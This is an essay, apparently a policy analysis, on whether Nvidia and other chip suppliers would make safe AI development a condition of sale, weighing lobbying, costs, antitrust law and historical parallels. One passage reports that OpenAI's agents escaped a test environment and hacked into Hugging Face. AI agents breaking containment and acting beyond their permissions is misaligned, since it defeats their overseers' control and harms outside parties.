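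However, Nvidia imposed its tracking requirement on buyers who could do little to resist. The requirement leaves out Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies own another 5%, which leaves less than a quarter for foreign neoclouds, American neoclouds, AI developers and governments combined. This choice is defensible, since smugglers are more likely to work through an obscure company in Southeast Asia than through Microsoft. But it means Nvidia has yet to impose a burdensome condition on a customer it can't easily replace.

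The conditions also all concern location and nationality. A neocloud in Singapore could install Fleet Intelligence, rent only to Europeans and Americans, and let its tenants train any model without testing it for dangerous abilities, and it would break none of the terms announced or reported in November. Even Nvidia's new security team, whose job is to assess risks to the United States from particular customers, would probably not treat a careless American AI developer as such a risk.

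It may never become clear whether Nvidia would keep tracking its customers once the pressure eased, because a mandate will replace its voluntary requirement within about a year if the defence bill passes with the Chip Security Act in it. It will be easier to see whether Nvidia keeps its 51% rule. The government's rule has made that limit nearly redundant for large cloud companies, but BIS issued the government's rule without Congress, and a later administration could withdraw it just as easily. Nvidia would then have to decide whether to keep its own limit, which it never put in writing.

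## Would chip suppliers require safe development from AI companies?

The conditions Nvidia set in November 2026 concern where its chips are and who rents them. No chip supplier has publicly set conditions on how customers build AI. One could argue from the lobbying record that none ever will unless a law forces it to. One step of that argument is wrong, but Nvidia's conduct gives other reasons to expect a similar result.

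### A condition specific enough to test

Suppose Nvidia supplied new chips to developers of the most powerful models only if they published a safety framework, let outside experts test their models before release, and reported serious incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment, to an outside body. A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

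Developers rent most of their chips, so Nvidia would have to write the condition into its contracts with cloud companies, much as some sellers now do with the ban on Chinese renters. If a cloud company rented new chips to a developer that had failed the condition, Nvidia would withhold the company's next delivery. The developer could keep using older chips, but it would soon fall behind. Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so rival developers would have far more computing power.

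Much of this would require little change from the largest American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, as has Nvidia, which trains its own models. SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires the biggest developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Outside testing would be the main new requirement, because SB 53 makes developers disclose the extent to which outsiders assessed their models but doesn't require any such assessment.

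### The argument from lobbying

The argument has four premises:

1. Chip suppliers fought US limits on who could buy their chips.
2. They did so because the limits would have cost them sales or control.
3. A safety condition would also cost them sales or control.
4. Suppliers don't accept such costs unless a law forces them to.

If all four premises are true, suppliers will not voluntarily set a safety condition. The fourth premise is easy to leave out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

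The first premise is true of Nvidia and, as far as anyone knows, of AMD. It isn't true of Amazon and Microsoft, which also design AI chips but backed the GAIN AI Act. The conclusion therefore covers only Nvidia and AMD, which mainly sell chips to others and account for most of the market.

The second premise combines two motives, protecting sales and keeping control, that predict different behaviour. Protecting sales best explains why Nvidia opposed country caps and limits on China. Keeping control better explains why it opposed compulsory tracking, because it later required tracking on its own terms. But a supplier that writes its own safety condition keeps control, so a company could fight every government mandate and still set its own conditions, as theories of self-regulation predict. Only the sales motive can therefore support the third premise.

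### Would a safety condition cost sales?

The best reason to doubt that opposition to export limits predicts opposition to safety conditions is that developers could meet safety conditions and keep buying chips. Export limits close whole markets, so a cloud company in Shanghai can do little to qualify, but a developer that lacks a safety framework can write one. If every developer preferred complying to losing its chips, a safety condition would exclude nobody and Nvidia would lose no sales.

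Conditions that change more of what developers do put more sales at risk, so a supplier that wants to keep every buyer would find it easiest to ask for very little. A developer could meet a loose condition with a vague safety framework and a friendly tester, and the supplier would get credit for it while losing almost no sales. A stricter condition might delay a release for two months while testers finished their work, or let them block it, and some developers would then prefer to run on Google's TPUs.

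Testing is an exception because it uses computing power. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang expects the computing power used to evaluate models to grow as much as tenfold. A rule that made developers test more could therefore increase chip sales, while one that made them pause training would probably reduce them. If Nvidia acts in the interest of its sales, it is much more likely to ask for tests than for pauses.

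The fourth premise is too strong. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026) reports that in 2025 Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers across Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and that tighter vetting left more than half its previous customers in the region without clearance to buy. So Nvidia is willing to turn away many customers. But it was presumably screening for smuggling, which export law already punishes, and it could sell the chips elsewhere. It would be more accurate to say that suppliers accept the cost of turning customers away when they would otherwise risk legal penalties or when that cost is small.

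### What a supplier would gain and lose

A safety condition pays for the supplier when

avoided liability, regulation and reputational harm > profit lost on refused buyers + cost of checking + profit lost on other buyers who leave

Suppose a developer that would have used $10 billion of Nvidia's chips a year, or about 330,000 at $30,000 each, fails the condition. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so about $7.5 billion of that is gross profit. Suppose also that checking developers costs $50 million a year, and that some other customers, worried that they will be next, move 0.5% of Nvidia's data-centre business to other suppliers. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year, so it would lose about another $1.6 billion of gross profit.

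The benefit of refusing to supply the developer is harder to estimate. If the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs Nvidia $50 billion in lawsuits, new regulation and lost business, and refusing halves that chance, then refusing is worth 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million a year.

If Nvidia refuses a sale during a shortage, it sells the chips to the next customer in the queue. If this delays payment by two weeks, Nvidia loses about $40 million at an interest rate of 10%. It can also resell any chips that the departing customers would have bought. When chips are plentiful, there is no queue, and Nvidia loses the whole margin on the lost sales.

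| Yearly effect on Nvidia | Shortage | Ample supply |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost on the refused developer | $40 million | $7.5 billion |
| Cost of checking developers | $50 million | $50 million |
| Profit lost on other buyers who leave | About zero | $1.6 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$90 million** | **$9.2 billion** |
| Avoided liability, regulation and reputational harm | $250 million | $250 million |

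On these assumptions, the condition pays for itself in a shortage, but costs about 37 times what it is worth when supply is ample. To break even with ample supply, the condition would have to cut the yearly chance of disaster by about 18 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance is 1%. Even if the disaster cost Nvidia $500 billion, the benefit would be only $2.5 billion.

The state of the market also affects whether developers would believe a supplier's threat to refuse them chips. The supplier does best if the threat alone makes every developer comply. In a shortage, a developer can see that refusing it would cost Nvidia almost nothing. When chips are plentiful, the developer knows that Nvidia would give up $7.5 billion by refusing, so it may reasonably expect an exception.

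Chips are scarce now. *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huang said at an event in London in October that supply and demand would eventually balance, "but not today". *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia has raised its growth forecast for the year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%.

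Nvidia would risk large losses if that forecast proved wrong. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. If demand fell, Nvidia would still have to pay for parts it didn't need. Refusing to sell to the developer in the example could then cost it the full $10 billion price, because it would already have paid to make the chips.

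### Why a shortage hasn't been enough

Nvidia's best chips have been in short supply for most of the time since 2023. If the comparison above is roughly right, Nvidia could have afforded to set a safety condition for years, so immediate lost sales can't fully explain why it hasn't.

Perhaps Nvidia sees less danger. If it put the chance of disaster at 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the benefit would fall to $25 million, and the condition wouldn't pay even in a shortage. Nvidia may also be thinking beyond the shortage, since a developer it refused to supply, like a lost Chinese customer, might switch to another company's chips for good.

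Liability may discourage chip suppliers from requiring safe development. American courts rarely hold the maker of a sound, general-purpose part responsible for what a customer builds with it. A supplier that started approving developers' safety work could take on a legal duty to do so carefully, and victims of an accident could sue it for approving the company responsible. Nvidia's lawyers might well advise it not to review developers' safety work at all.

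Most of the harm from a disaster would also fall on people other than the chip supplier. If the disaster cost the world $1 trillion, halving a 1% annual chance of it would be worth $5 billion a year to the public, 20 times what it is worth to Nvidia in the example. So a supplier can weigh its own costs and benefits correctly and still do much less than the public would want.

### A few very large buyers

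Nvidia sells most of its chips to a handful of companies. Of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, $60.1 billion, or 56%, came from the giant cloud and internet companies it calls hyperscale customers. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, came from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses.

EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports that one direct customer, which Nvidia did not name, provided 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July. Nvidia took in $96.2 billion that quarter, so this customer spent about $15.4 billion. At Nvidia's average margin, its gross profit on those sales would have been around $11.5 billion. Over the first half of the financial year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. Some of them may be server makers, so these figures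 don't show how much of Nvidia's output any one AI developer uses.

Having so few buyers makes a safety condition easier to introduce, but each buyer is large enough to bargain, and of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, all but Oracle design their own AI chips. Google depends least on Nvidia, since TPUs supply about four-fifths of its computing power.

AI developers also differ in how much they depend on Nvidia. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia, though it agreed in October 2025 to develop a chip with Broadcom, and xAI relies on Nvidia heavily. A condition set by Nvidia alone would therefore put the most pressure on xAI, OpenAI and smaller developers, and very little on Google. Nvidia would be restricting some of its best customers while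 barely affecting a company that competes with it in chips.

It has more leverage over the neoclouds, which don't design their own chips and make up a growing share of its sales. In November, it imposed tracking on the foreign ones.

### Huang's promise to cut off unsafe developers

In October 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible AI developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied. He said Nvidia would talk to the developer first, and that Nvidia would only go so far in judging how other companies use a general-purpose technology.

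Huang's voluntary yes is the nearest Nvidia has come to a safety condition, and it counts against the simplest version of the argument from lobbying. But he didn't define unsafe development, describe a test that a developer could fail or set a deadline for fixing problems. In the same interview he said that the current level of concern about AI was unwarranted, so he presumably didn't have any existing customer in mind.

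Huang had already had an occasion to act when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that Nvidia has agreed to buy. He discussed the incident in September with Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* podcast host. As Dina recounts, he described it as two engineering problems. OpenAI had not isolated the agents properly, and it had not taught them which ways of reaching a goal were off limits. He added that if labs really could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

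Nvidia has not announced any limit on OpenAI's chips since then. It may have raised the matter privately, as Huang says he would do first. But the incident was serious, and Nvidia could easily have sold the chips to someone else at the time. If that wasn't enough to make Nvidia withhold them, its threshold for doing so is high. Nvidia is also an investor in OpenAI, so cutting off OpenAI would reduce the value of its own stake.

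A promise made in an interview also depends on who is running the company. While Huang was out in November, nobody said whether his interim successor, Colette Kress, considered his promise company policy. On November 17, Nvidia's chairman insisted that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, according to Wheatley. The board reinstated him six days later.

### Nvidia's record on AI safety rules

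Huang has been more supportive of safety testing than of laws that require it. *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said of AI products, "If it's not ready, just hold it back," at a summit convened by King Charles in September. He told Klein that he supported third-party safety auditors, one of the requests in a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI labs. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs, while most labs put 80% into making their models more capable.

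But he rejected the letter's central claim that competition makes it hard for any one lab to slow down by itself. In his view, nobody is pushing the labs to release untested products. If he believes that, he has little reason to pressure them himself to develop safely, because a responsible lab can wait and one that doesn't will face civil and perhaps criminal liability.

Jensen Huang's position on AI legislation has been fairly consistent. In December 2025 he warned that "state-by-state AI regulation would drag this industry into a halt", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Legislators in at least 30 states were then considering AI bills with different standards, so his complaint had some merit. But state laws such as SB 53 were also among the few American rules that made developers publish frameworks and report incidents. In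 September 2026 he said at the Dreamforce technology conference that AI needed no new laws and that companies should run as fast as they can, pausing only if a product became unsafe. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang isn't opposed to regulation as such but calls the current debate a "distraction".

Huang took the same approach to chips in 2025, when he said he supported export controls but called the GAIN AI Act even more harmful than the AI Diffusion Rule. People who support a kind of regulation can have good reasons to oppose particular versions of it. Still, his general support is little evidence of which rule he would accept.

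Nvidia has also attacked the motives of people who worry about AI. The word "doomer" in its line about "doomer science fiction" is a common insult for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. In the same statement, quoted by Gizmodo, Nvidia accused "pundits" of feeding Congress fake news about chip supply. Huang told Klein that it was irresponsible of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to put the chance of societal destruction at 10%. A company that regards such warnings as fiction could still require ordinary testing, but it would be unlikely to stop selling to a developer because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

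The safety work that Nvidia supports tends to help its business. It is building a team to vet AI agents before customers deploy them, because it thinks distrust is holding back sales of agents. It will provide its $250 million for British AI safety research as time on advanced computers. The research may still be valuable, and a company can care about safety and profit from it. But none of this requires Nvidia to give up a sale, so it doesn't show what Nvidia would do if safety and sales conflicted. Without a law, a mild testing requirement, which developers could meet by buying more computing power, seems quite possible, but one that held back a large customer seems unlikely.

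### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. A company with about 90% of a market has less freedom, because refusing to sell can be illegal if it helps the company keep or extend its monopoly. A developer that Nvidia turned away could argue that Nvidia's real aim was to favour the developers it has invested in. Nvidia could rebut this claim more easily if it published its criteria and let an independent body apply them.

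A joint condition would carry more legal risk. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers and makers who had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild had argued that it was protecting its members from theft. If Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed to refuse the same developer, they could face a similar case, even if they had good safety reasons. This risk matters because a joint condition would stop a refused developer from turning to another supplier. The government could remove the risk with an antitrust exemption, but Huang was dismissive when AI labs asked for antitrust relief so that they could slow down together.

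### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements the next year to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then resisted limits for more than a decade, partly through an industry group, arguing that the science was uncertain.

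DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. In early March 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its promise, but it refused to stop production. About three weeks later, after a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

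So a company that fights a limit may later go further than the law requires, and today's opposition is a poor guide to what a supplier will do in ten years. But DuPont acted only after governments had, and Grey's explanation, that it hoped to gain market share with cleaner products, also fits. DuPont's 1975 promise resembles Huang's. A person or company can promise to stop when the danger is clear while keeping the right to decide when that is, and DuPont took 13 years to decide.

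The comparison with chips fails because Nvidia has much more revenue at stake. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and DuPont could sell the same customers a substitute. Data centres bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and the company has no safer chip to offer, because the same processor can run a careful experiment or a reckless one.

### Smith & Wesson and the boycott

Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, agreed in March 2000 to set conditions for its buyers. About 30 cities and counties were suing gun makers over the costs of gun violence, and the Clinton administration was threatening a suit of its own. In return for relief from some of these cases, the company promised to fit its guns with locks and to supply only dealers that followed a code of conduct. These dealers had to complete a background check before every sale, however long it took, and make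 anyone buying several guns at once wait two weeks for all but the first.

The National Rifle Association accused the company of surrender, and gun owners and some dealers boycotted it. Its sales fell by an estimated 40%. No other large manufacturer signed the agreement. The attorneys general of New York and Connecticut investigated whether competitors had organised the boycott illegally. In 2001 the company's British owner, which had paid about $112 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million to a buyer that also took on its debts. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement, and in 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from most lawsuits of the kind that had led to the agreement.

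The Smith & Wesson case supports the premise that conditions reduce sales, and it suggests that the loss can be far greater than the 0.5% assumed for Nvidia's other customers. Smith & Wesson also had to act through intermediaries, as a chip supplier would, by holding dealers responsible for what they did with its products. It accepted the conditions to escape lawsuits, so nothing kept them in force once that threat was gone.

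Gun buyers had two advantages that AI developers lack. They could buy a similar pistol from another maker the same day, and many of them saw the boycott as a defence of a constitutional right. A developer that boycotted Nvidia during a shortage would have to find hundreds of thousands of other chips and rewrite much of its software, while its competitors took its place in Nvidia's queue. A boycott of Nvidia is therefore unlikely for now, though it would be easier to organise once Google and Amazon had chips to spare.
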